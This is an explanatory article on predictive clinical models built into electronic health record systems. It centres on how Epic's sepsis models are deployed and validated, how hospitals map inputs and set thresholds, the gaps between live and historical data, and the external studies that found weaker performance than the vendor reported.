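# Clinical AI models built into electronic health record platforms: validation, updates, reuse and responsibility

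## What does it mean to build a clinical AI model into a health record system?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital keeps its patients' records and clinicians order tests, drugs and procedures. The company that sells and maintains it, called the vendor, usually sells to health systems, which are organisations that run one or more hospitals. Many vendors also supply predictive models that run inside the record and use data already in a patient's chart to estimate how likely an event is, such as a return to hospital within 30 days. The best-known models come from Epic Systems, the largest American vendor, which released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018 (ESM v1) and a rebuilt version in 2022 (ESM v2). Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients who get fluids and antibiotics promptly are more likely to survive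 it.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Every 15 minutes during her stay, the record system uses the data that staff and machines have entered about her to compute a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the inputs to one such model, ESM v2, include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. At 2:00 her score is 9. Then her blood pressure drops, a worrying blood result arrives, and by 2:45 the score is 31. The hospital has set its alert threshold at 25, so her nurse or doctor sees an on-screen prompt to consider treatment for sepsis, without anyone having requested it or entered extra data.

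The number the model gives a patient is the score. When a score reaches the threshold, the software shows staff an alert. Strictly speaking, the model becomes a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, only when somebody picks a threshold. Until then, it only ranks patients. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 as a starting point for evaluating ESM v2, but each health system chooses its own. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

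### Measuring performance: 1,000 patients

Most of the arguments about these models turn on a handful of measures, and it is easiest to see them on one set of numbers. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran ESM v2 at three hospitals around Boston over 31,951 hospital stays, without showing the scores to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. Scaled down to 1,000 patients, with a threshold of 25, their results look like this:

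| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached 25 (flagged) | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Score stayed below 25 | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, which here is 20 of 33 (62% in the full data, before rounding to whole patients). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, which is 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or go on to develop it, which is 20 of 140 (14.5% in the full data). About six in seven alerts are therefore false, despite a specificity of nearly 88%, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to 1. Flagging about an eighth of the larger group produces 120 false alerts, compared with 20 true ones.

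PPV therefore depends on how common the condition is. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same on a ward where 100 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, PPV would rise to about 36%. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between patient groups. Among patients under 34 in the Boston data, the threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 99%; among those over 69, it gave 67% and 68%. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but PPV was lower (13.7% against 22.9%) because so many older patients without sepsis also scored above 25. The same model at the same threshold can therefore perform quite differently in two hospitals if one has an older population.

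AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 33 patients with sepsis and the 967 without form 31,911 such pairs. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86, so the patient with sepsis would have the higher score in about 27,400 of them. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

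AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if the vendor halved every score. Calibration would change, because it measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model puts 100 patients at 10% risk, about 10 of them should develop the condition. The Epic sepsis score is not a probability, although its scale of 0 to 100 makes it look like one. Every flagged patient in the table scored at least 25, but only 14.5% of them had sepsis.

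PPV also depends on what is counted. A patient who stays five days receives about 480 scores, but the table counts each patient once, using the highest score (for patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began). When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, PPV fell to about 4%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is closer to what a clinician faces when alerts arrive one at a time. Anyone comparing two published results needs to know which method each used.

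### Three places to get a model

A hospital can use a predictive model from its EHR vendor, buy one from another company, or build its own.

Epic trains its models on data from a few hospitals and offers them to all its customers, either as they are or after localisation (retraining or tuning the model on one site's historical data). Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) found published outside tests of seven Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. These models predict sepsis, deterioration on the ward (an unplanned move to intensive care, or death), readmission, death in intensive care, the need for end-of-life planning, whether an emergency patient will need a bed, and whether an outpatient will miss their appointment.

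A third party may have a better model, or one for a problem that the EHR vendor ignores, but its software needs live data from the record and a way to show results to clinicians. Connecting it requires engineering work, another contract, another security review and some dependence on the EHR vendor's goodwill. A model that the hospital builds itself can closely fit local patients and habits, but the hospital needs staff who can build it, connect it and maintain it for years. Few small hospitals have such staff. In the 2025 national survey, hospitals in larger systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have built their own predictive models, after adjustment for size, ownership and finances.

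The vendor's model avoids nearly all of this trouble. The vendor already has the data, a contract with the hospital and a support desk that the hospital uses. In some cases adoption takes a few clicks. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* describes an Epic end-of-life score that clinicians at one medical centre could add as a column to their own patient lists. The oncology team there began to doubt some of its predictions only after using it with their patients, which illustrates how little ease of adoption has to do with accuracy.

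### How many hospitals use them, and for what

The best figures on adoption come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to the chief executives of US hospitals and that federal health officials analyse. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI integrated with their EHR (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). "Predictive AI" here includes ordinary statistical regression as well as machine learning. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 52% of hospitals had machine learning in the record in 2024, and a further 16% had only simpler statistical models.

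Richwine and colleagues report that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 57% had it integrated with the record. The 57% is probably not a real fall from the earlier 71%, because the newer survey asked separately about tools inside and outside the record, and some hospitals may have moved their answer from one category to the other. About half of hospitals respond each year (the analysts weight the answers to represent the rest), and one person answers for each hospital, so differences of a few points deserve little attention.

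In 2024, roughly four in five hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their EHR vendor. Many hospitals named more than one source.

| Source of predictive models | 2024 (Everson and colleagues) | 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EHR vendor | 78% | 74% |
| Third party | 51% | 68% |
| Built by the hospital | 48% | 55% |

The jump in third-party models may be partly due to the inclusion of tools outside the record in 2025. Record vendors are still the most common source, and the choice of vendor seems to matter. Hospitals on Epic were 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI than hospitals on other systems, again after adjustment. Some of that gap may exist because hospitals that wanted such tools chose Epic partly to get them.

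The most common clinical use is the one in the opening example. In 2025, 70% of all hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients. To identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, 59% used it, while 53% used it for scheduling, 53% for billing and 41% to recommend treatments. Interpreting medical images (55%) is an exception in sourcing, because nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that did this relied entirely on suppliers other than their EHR vendor. The vendor's advantage is greatest when a model uses the structured data in the record, and scans are not structured data. Generative AI, which produces new text such as a draft clinical note from a recorded conversation, follows a similar pattern. In 2025, 77% of hospitals used it, and more of them got it from third parties (85%) than from their EHR vendor (61%).

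### Who does what

With software as a service, customers pay to use a program that the supplier maintains and often runs on its own computers, but they do not get a copy to own and alter. Hospitals use a vendor's predictive model on broadly these terms, wherever the model runs. The hospital receives scores and can adjust some settings, while the vendor keeps the design and issues new versions. Customers do not all move to a new version together. In August 2025, nearly three years after ESM v2 came out, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still on ESM v1.

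Several parties therefore share responsibility. The vendor builds and documents the model. The health system decides whether to switch it on, where to set the threshold and who gets the alert. The clinician decides how to respond to each alert. The patient, whose data feed the score, bears the consequences, which can include late antibiotics if the model misses a case, or unnecessary tests and drugs if someone acts on a false alarm. Regulators set the rules for what vendors must disclose and which software needs approval before sale.

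### Why the evidence is mostly about Epic

Epic had 43.7% of American acute care hospitals and 56.9% of hospital beds in 2025, according to figures from KLAS Research, a firm that tracks health software, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health, formerly Cerner, had 21.9% of hospitals and Meditech 14.7%. Epic's larger share of beds shows that it is strongest in big hospitals, and most of the researchers who publish such tests work in big teaching hospitals. The counts are approximate. Oracle Health has declined for two years to give KLAS a list of its new contracts, and KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* describes the data as "directionally correct". The hospital association's 2024 survey put Epic at 52% of hospitals, Oracle at 20% and Meditech at 16%, probably because it covers a slightly different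 set of hospitals.

The market is different outside the United States. In KLAS's latest worldwide count, reported by HIT Consultant (2026), vendors that operate across several regions won only 34% of the hospitals that chose a new system, and local companies won most of the rest. Yet of the 22 outside tests of Epic's models that Patel and colleagues gathered, only one took place outside the United States, in Lucerne, Switzerland. Results for Epic's models in American hospitals are a reasonable guide to the kinds of problem that any vendor's model may have. They are much less useful for judging how accurate an Oracle or Meditech model is, or how any of these models would perform in a country with different patients and record-keeping.

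A hospital that switches on a vendor's model is relying on a product that another company built from other hospitals' patients. The model may not work on the hospital's own patients, and retraining may not fix it. About a third of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had not tested most of their models for accuracy on local data, so many would not know whether their models worked. Even an accurate score may not improve patients' health. Sharing a model also raises questions about who changes it, who would notice if it got worse, what happens when hundreds of hospitals depend on it, and who is responsible when its errors cause harm. All of these issues depend on how the software runs and which parts of it are the same across hospitals.

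## How does the model run, and which parts can be shared between hospitals?

In the opening example, the patient's data went through several pieces of software, some belonging to the hospital and some to the vendor, between the worrying blood result and the 2:45 alert. Erkin Ötles, who put prediction models into Epic's system at the University of Michigan, describes that path in *Healthcare AI Infrastructure*. Other vendors have different names for the parts, but the order of the steps should be much the same.

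### From the chart to the alert

Chronicles, Epic's database for live clinical data, stores the blood pressures that nurses enter, heart rates from bedside monitors and results from the laboratory's software.

A scheduled job then starts, every 15 minutes for the sepsis model. It runs a report that pulls data from Chronicles into a table with one row per patient and one column per input (age, latest heart rate, latest white cell count and so on). Someone must already have decided which of the hospital's own entries belong in each column, a task called input mapping. The model may have a single input for lactate, a blood chemical that often rises in sepsis, while the hospital files lactate under one code for the main laboratory and another for the bedside analyser. Nurses may chart oxygen treatment in several different rows, depending on the device. An analyst (a hospital employee who configures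 the record software) has to find them all. When the Boston health system Mass General Brigham set up ESM v2, Epic fixed the model's design, list of inputs and training settings, and hospital staff matched each input to a local equivalent, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Next, the software sends the table to the model. Epic's cloud platform runs models in an isolated Python environment on Microsoft's Azure servers, while some other models run inside the hospital's own installation of the record. The model turns each row into a score, and the platform writes the score back to a part of Chronicles reserved for predictions.

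At this point, no clinician has seen the score. The hospital's analysts configure a separate rule that raises an alert when the score crosses the threshold. The alert appears in Hyperspace, the program clinicians use on hospital computers. The score can instead fill a column in a patient list, where doctors will notice it only if they look. Because the rule is separate from the model, a hospital can change the threshold without changing the model. It can also run the model with no rule or display (silent running).

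### Three routes into the record

Kashyap, Morse and colleagues interviewed staff at 20 American academic health systems in early 2020 for *A survey of extant organizational and computational setups for deploying predictive models* (2021). Twelve sites ran their EHR vendor's models on the vendor's infrastructure. Most of those models arrived pretrained, so the sites supplied live data but no training data. Ten sites used their own models, in widely varying arrangements. Eight sites ran home-built models on separate systems outside the record. The counts are old and cover only academic centres, but hospitals still choose among the same options.

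A hospital that builds a model can run it on the vendor's platform. Ötles did this with MCURES, a model that predicted deterioration in patients admitted with acute respiratory failure during the COVID-19 pandemic. At the time, Epic offered two ways to do it. Epic could rebuild a model from a file written in the Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML), a standard format for describing models, but only for a handful of simple model types. The Michigan team instead packaged its own Python code for Epic's cloud. Epic's software moved the data to and from the cloud, which is a large part of the work and most of the security risk. But the team could use only the code libraries that Epic provided, and had to fit each patient's history into one row of a table. The hospital's analysts controlled much of the configuration but rarely worked with the model's builders, and Ötles compares the result to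 "a big game of telephone".

The third route keeps the model on servers that the hospital or another company controls, and connects it to the record. The best-documented example is Stanford's DEPLOYR (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023). A doctor might sign an order for a blood test, which triggers Epic to send a request containing the patient's identifier to the model's address on the hospital's internal network. The service then retrieves the patient's diagnoses, medications and earlier results from Chronicles, computes a prediction and returns it to the record. DEPLOYR can also run on a timer, but then the service must first get a list of the patients on a given unit from Epic, because there is no order to identify the patient.

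Two standards make such a connection easier. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a format for exchanging health data that lets a program request a patient's laboratory results in the same way from different record systems. US law requires support for it. The second standard, CDS Hooks, lets the record system call an outside service when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, and display the advice that the service returns. Epic supports this method as well as an older one based on a document format called CDA, which DEPLOYR used. An outside model still depends on the record vendor, because Stanford also needed interfaces that belong to Epic alone. For instance, an outside service has to use the interface of Epic's own modelling platform to put a score in Epic's special column in the patient list.

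Michigan uses a simpler outside connection for a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often in hospital patients on antibiotics). The model runs once a day. The research database produces a report at about 5 am, a Windows machine scores it at about 6 am and saves a file to a shared folder, and another program loads the file into Epic. The team wanted to adjust the alert threshold without going into Epic, so it combined the alert decision and the score in one number. A value of 1.56 means "alert, score 56", and a value starting with zero means no alert. Daily scoring is fine for an infection that develops over days in hospital, but would be too infrequent for sepsis.

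Record systems other than Epic also have outside connections. *Utilizing patient data from the veterans administration electronic health record* (2017) describes three decision-support tools that read live data from the US Veterans Affairs system through its web services. The tools covered HIV prognosis, nerve pain and unsuitable prescriptions in older adults, and clinicians could open two of them from a menu in the record.

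| Route | Where the model runs | Who maps the inputs | Main constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's own model | Vendor's cloud or the site's installation | Site's staff, to the vendor's list | Vendor fixes the design |
| Hospital's model on the vendor's platform | Vendor's cloud | Site's analysts and the model's builders | Approved code libraries and table-shaped data |
| Outside service | Servers that the hospital or a third party controls | The service's developers | Somebody must secure and maintain the connection |

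A hospital can run different models in different ways. *Comparing Approaches to Implementing Predictive Models in Electronic Health Records* (McCoy, Ende and colleagues, 2025) compares four approaches in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, each suited to different clinical needs, scale and workflow. Using several approaches seems sensible, because a sepsis alert needs fresh data every few minutes, while a model that runs when a doctor orders a test needs an event to start it. A hospital with both will probably end up with more than one technical setup.

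### What hospitals can share

A vendor can write a model's code once and run it for hundreds of hospitals, but the parts that depend on each hospital's own records, patients and practices are harder to share.

| Part | Shared or local |
| --- | --- |
| Code and model design | Shared |
| Hosting and security | Shared on a vendor's platform |
| Connection to the record and alert display | Mostly shared among one vendor's customers |
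| Input mapping | Local |
| Parameters (the numbers that training sets) | Shared if the model comes pretrained, local after localisation |
| Threshold | Local |
| Workflow and staff | Local |

Suppose designing and hosting a model costs F, and fitting it to one site costs L. Then *n* sites spend F + *n*L in total, or F/*n* + L each. As *n* grows, the cost per site falls towards L. A health system whose hospitals all use one installation of the record can probably do most of the mapping once, so *n* is closer to the number of health systems using the model than to the number of hospitals.

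Few figures have been published on what it costs a hospital to validate and integrate a model, and they come from models that hospitals built or adapted themselves. Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017), in *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, put the cost for one kidney-disease tool at Duke University's health system at $217,138. They estimated that repeating the development and validation across all American multihospital systems would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times the Duke figure. Both figures probably overstate the cost of switching on a vendor's model today, since the vendor has already connected it to the health record.

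For MCURES, analysts had to build and check every column of the input report by hand, so the work grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The Michigan team had been testing models with thousands of inputs, and cut them to about ten once it saw how much work each one took. Early experiments suggested that this would lower AUROC by less than 10% in relative terms. *Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar reduction at the University of Wisconsin, where the team cut a model that predicts falls after an emergency visit from about 725 inputs to 15. The team also replaced a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) with a simpler regression, partly because this was the health system's first such model and its IT staff wanted something easy to run. It still took 15 months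 from the first talks with operational staff to active use.

Much of the Wisconsin team's work was about the clinic rather than the software. The alert suggested a referral to a falls clinic that could see a limited number of patients a week, so the team set the threshold to match the clinic's capacity. The team also had to place the alert at discharge, later than the alert's designers wanted, because the chart did not contain all the inputs until then. Another hospital with a bigger clinic, or with nurses who chart in a different order, would have to make both decisions again. A vendor therefore cannot supply one threshold that suits every hospital, even apart from the differences between health systems that Wong and colleagues found.

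Standards reduce the local work but do not remove it. FHIR sets the format for exchanging laboratory results, but each hospital must still work out which of its codes mean lactate. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (2014) made an early case, based on economies of scale, for one cloud service to advise institutions with different record systems, and called for more work on aligning their terminologies. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 23 American networks that pool record data. Most of the networks convert the data to a common structure, but variation between sites remained after conversion and models still needed local recalibration. Of the 34 modelling studies they found, only four reported a model in use or tested on live patients, although some of the other models may have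 gone into use later.

A model's parameters sometimes work well at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model built at Duke, on 205,005 visits in a community health system and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 at its four sites. Even so, vendors now recommend local adjustment. After a review of outside tests found uneven results for Epic's models, a spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that Epic's guidance to customers already favours local validation and customisation.

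Stanford spreads the cost of its infrastructure over many models, whereas a vendor spreads it over many hospitals. Once DEPLOYR existed, its developers could run twelve models through the same connection, so each added model lowered the cost per model. Only an institution with many models gains much from this, and it needs people to maintain them. Half of the sites that Kashyap and colleagues interviewed relied on separate research teams, which built models and then asked the IT department to install them. Kashyap and colleagues thought these projects were more likely to be abandoned when nobody could arrange long-term support.

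### Historical data and live data

Developers usually train and test a model on historical data, which hospitals copy from the live record into databases that can handle large queries. At Michigan, an overnight job copies data from Chronicles, the live database, into a second database, Clarity, and another job moves it into a research warehouse. An entry typically takes between a day and a week to get there. By then it may have changed, because doctors cancel drug orders, clinicians revise dates, and professional coders add diagnoses. The warehouse usually holds the final version, but a model in live use has only what is in the chart when it runs.

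The Wisconsin team found this out when it looked at its diagnosis codes. Coders had entered most of them days after the emergency visit, but the research data showed them as part of the visit, as if the model could use them during it. The team replaced the codes with the patient's chief complaint, the reason given for coming in, which is available from the start. If the team had kept the codes, the model would have looked more accurate in testing than it could be in use.

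In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured how much this matters for the *C. difficile* model. They ran it silently on 26,864 live hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021 and compared its performance with that on historical data from the year before. Because both the year and the data source had changed, they later pulled the same 2020–21 stays from the warehouse and scored them again to separate the two effects.

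| Data | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| 2019–20, from the warehouse | 0.778 |
| 2020–21, from the warehouse | 0.783 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 |

The model's score for ranking patients fell by 0.011 in total. It rose by 0.005 with the change of year (from 0.778 to 0.783), even though the new year was a pandemic year, and fell by 0.016 with the change of data source (from 0.783 to 0.767). The whole loss therefore came with the switch to live data, but it is small and, with only 188 infections, could easily be chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, and nearly all of that came with the change of year.

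The average loss was small, but the live and warehouse data often disagreed. Of the model's 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, 77% differed between the two versions on at least one patient-day, and a fifth differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Some differences came from errors, such as software on each data path converting the same location information into different codes. Others came from the way records are normally updated. For example, the laboratory's flag for an abnormal result could appear up to a day after the result. Differences in medication history affected performance most. When the researchers replaced the live medication history with the warehouse version, AUROC over the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. They fixed part of the problem by using the drugs that nurses had given instead of the drugs that doctors had ordered, because orders change more often.

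Stanford's twelve models, which predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal, all did worse live than on historical data. The AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 for abnormal calcium and from 0.79 to 0.71 for abnormal sodium. The historical data covered 2015 to 2021 and the live test was in early 2023, so some of the loss may be drift. Corbin and colleagues also suspected that some data in the warehouse was not yet in the live record, and that the mapping between the two was imperfect. Their design cannot separate these causes, but a hospital can decide whether to switch a model on without doing so, and the researchers recommend basing that decision on live performance.

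Late data can also make some scores unusable. Epic advised Wong and colleagues to discard ESM v2 scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count had come back, because early scores varied too much. The study therefore excluded cases that met the definition of sepsis in that hour with no blood count available, which were between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. In live use, the model has no dependable score for such patients before sepsis begins.

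One remedy is to include live data in development. Before a hospital can run its own model on Epic's platform, the builders need a report drawn directly from Chronicles, usually a small extract covering current patients. *Healthcare AI Infrastructure* suggests using this extract alongside the large historical dataset, because the extract comes through the same path as the data the finished model will receive.

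### Errors that raise no alarm

The simplest failure is an outage, when the model doesn't run and patients get no new score. The *C. difficile* model failed to run on 10 of 356 days, after a fault in the feed that reports admissions, transfers and discharges delayed some of the data. Of the 46 hospital stays whose live and warehouse scores differed most, 41 included many days on which the live system had failed. Staff can spot an outage fairly easily if the screen goes blank, but they may miss it if the patient list still shows yesterday's score.

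A missing input is harder to spot, because the model keeps producing scores. Suppose a laboratory files lactate results from a new analyser under a new code, and nobody adds the code to the mapping. Doctors still see the results in the chart, but the model receives none. ESM v2 consists of many decision trees and accepts missing values, so it would process a patient with a dangerously high lactate as if the test had never been ordered. In the training data, untested patients were probably healthier than average, because doctors tend to order lactate when they are worried.

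Sometimes the software fills in a missing entry with a normal value. In the Mass General Brigham version of ESM v2, a patient with no entry for oxygen treatment counts as breathing room air. This is reasonable because nurses have little reason to chart oxygen they aren't giving. But a patient who is receiving oxygen also counts as breathing room air if it was charted in a row that nobody mapped.

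An invented model, much simpler than Epic's, illustrates the possible effect. It starts from −4.0, adds points for each risk factor, and converts the total *t* into a score of 100 ÷ (1 + e^−*t*). A hospital opens a new unit where nurses chart high-flow oxygen in a new row that the mapping does not include. The 70-year-old patient from the opening example moves to that unit.

| Input | In her chart | Oxygen row mapped | Oxygen row not mapped |
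| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Age over 65 | 70 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Fast breathing | 26 breaths a minute | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Low blood pressure | 92 systolic | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Oxygen treatment | High-flow oxygen | +1.2 | 0 (room air) |
| Total | | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Score | | 31 | 12 |

With a threshold of 25, only the correct mapping produces an alert. The report ran, the model computed a valid score from valid inputs, and the platform filed it on time, so there was no error for the software to log. Her nurse can see the oxygen running and her score of 12 on the same screen, and may well find the score reassuring. The fault affects only patients who need high-flow oxygen, who are among the sickest in the hospital.

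Monitoring the inputs can catch this. DEPLOYR's dashboard tracks the average of each input over time, so if many patients moved to the new unit, it would show the recorded share of patients on oxygen dropping within days. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would have to wait for enough sepsis cases, and one small unit might not have enough in a year to noticeably change the overall AUROC.

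## How well did the first widely deployed sepsis model work outside its maker's tests?

Epic built ESM v1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs like the invented model in the oxygen example. Training chooses weights that fit past cases but penalises large ones, so an input keeps a large weight only if it clearly helps. This makes the model less likely to learn quirks of the training data. The inputs cover personal details, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic intended the score to be an estimated probability, so a score of 6 meant a 6% chance of sepsis.

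By June 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. There was very little outside evidence on whether it worked. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the early warning score already in use at five Colorado hospitals, over 8,206 hospital stays in 2017. One of the nine authors worked for Epic. The model did better than the older score, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the patient's first lactate test, by which time doctors may well have suspected sepsis. The model did not run in the hospitals' emergency departments, which the researchers thought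 might explain some of the delay.

### The Michigan test

In June 2021 a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation of the model. The team used the scores the model had computed for 27,697 adults over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only scores from before sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

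The hospital had adopted a threshold of 6, and Epic recommended something between 5 and 8. At 6, the 38,455 stays divide like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached 6 (flagged) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33%). Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff would have to assess about eight to find one case if they assessed each patient only once. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

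Epic disputed this. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". Epic argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team (staff who go to any hospital patient who is getting worse), while ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alarms. Each health system has to tune the threshold for its own users.

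The objection to the threshold is reasonable for the 18% and 12% figures, though the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. The objection does not apply to the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would also have caught fewer cases than the 33% that the model caught at 6.

Both sides also cited as evidence the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics within three hours of onset. The researchers pointed out that they made up only 7% of all patients with sepsis. Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 people "who otherwise might have been missed". A better comparison is with all the patients with sepsis who were treated late. Of the 1,709 cases that the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 gives roughly 860 patients treated late,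 of whom the model flagged about a fifth. However, staff would have had to work through 38 flagged patients for each one of the 183. Some of the 183 may also have had doctors who already suspected sepsis but were slow to treat it, so an alert would have told them little.

The dispute was also partly about secrecy. The Michigan team objected that vendors' performance figures were in confidential documents that no journal had reviewed. Epic replied that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and the inputs. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), a post by two of the company's clinicians, added that every health system could use Epic's "validation utility" to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients. Outsiders still could not check the model, and few customers had published what they found. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that accompanied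 the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called for outside tests before wide clinical use. They also worried that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models at all, which would leave it to developers to publish the details or share their code.

### Nine more hospitals

Michigan's hospital is a big academic centre, and its patients might have been unusually hard to sort. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked at over 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers. Sorted by how common sepsis was, they are:

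| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |

The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A high sepsis rate cannot lower AUROC by itself, because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. The more likely cause is the patients without sepsis. On a cancer ward, many of them have a fast heart rate or an abnormal blood count because of their disease or its treatment, so a weighted sum of such inputs will rank them close to the patients who have sepsis. The same overlap probably lowered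 the second version's specificity among older patients in Boston.

These traits tend to occur together, so nine hospitals are too few to show which matters most, and hospital H does not fit the pattern well. The researchers suggested that the model might work best at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That is a problem for a sepsis alarm, because the model ranked patients only slightly better than chance at hospitals A and B, which had the most cases. Even the 0.72 at hospitals C and I was below Epic's range.

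### What counts as a case of sepsis

Differences in the patients studied therefore explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. The outcome Epic chose for the model to predict explains another part.

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so anyone who trains or evaluates a model must choose a rule for deciding which past patients had it and when it started. That rule produces the outcome label, which the model learns to predict. Epic counted the stays that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, objected to this rule in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing practice varies between hospitals and between departments. Clinicians also miss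 sepsis, so a model trained this way learns to predict the cases they recognised, at the moment they recognised them. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may never be billed for it, and would then be labelled in the training data as not having sepsis.

The Michigan team used a stricter label. It counted a stay as sepsis if the stay met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A stay that did not meet those criteria still counted if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis and the chart also showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one failing organ within six hours of each other.

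The choice of label can considerably affect a model's measured performance. Bennett and colleagues used billing codes, and 18% of their Colorado stays had sepsis, compared with 7% at Michigan. Their PPV was 44%, against Michigan's 12%. The label explains only part of this gap because the hospitals also differed in other ways (the Colorado figures come from 15 selected units, four of them intensive care). Still, a hospital that read the Colorado results and then measured its own model against chart-based criteria could have found much worse performance even if nothing was wrong with its installation.

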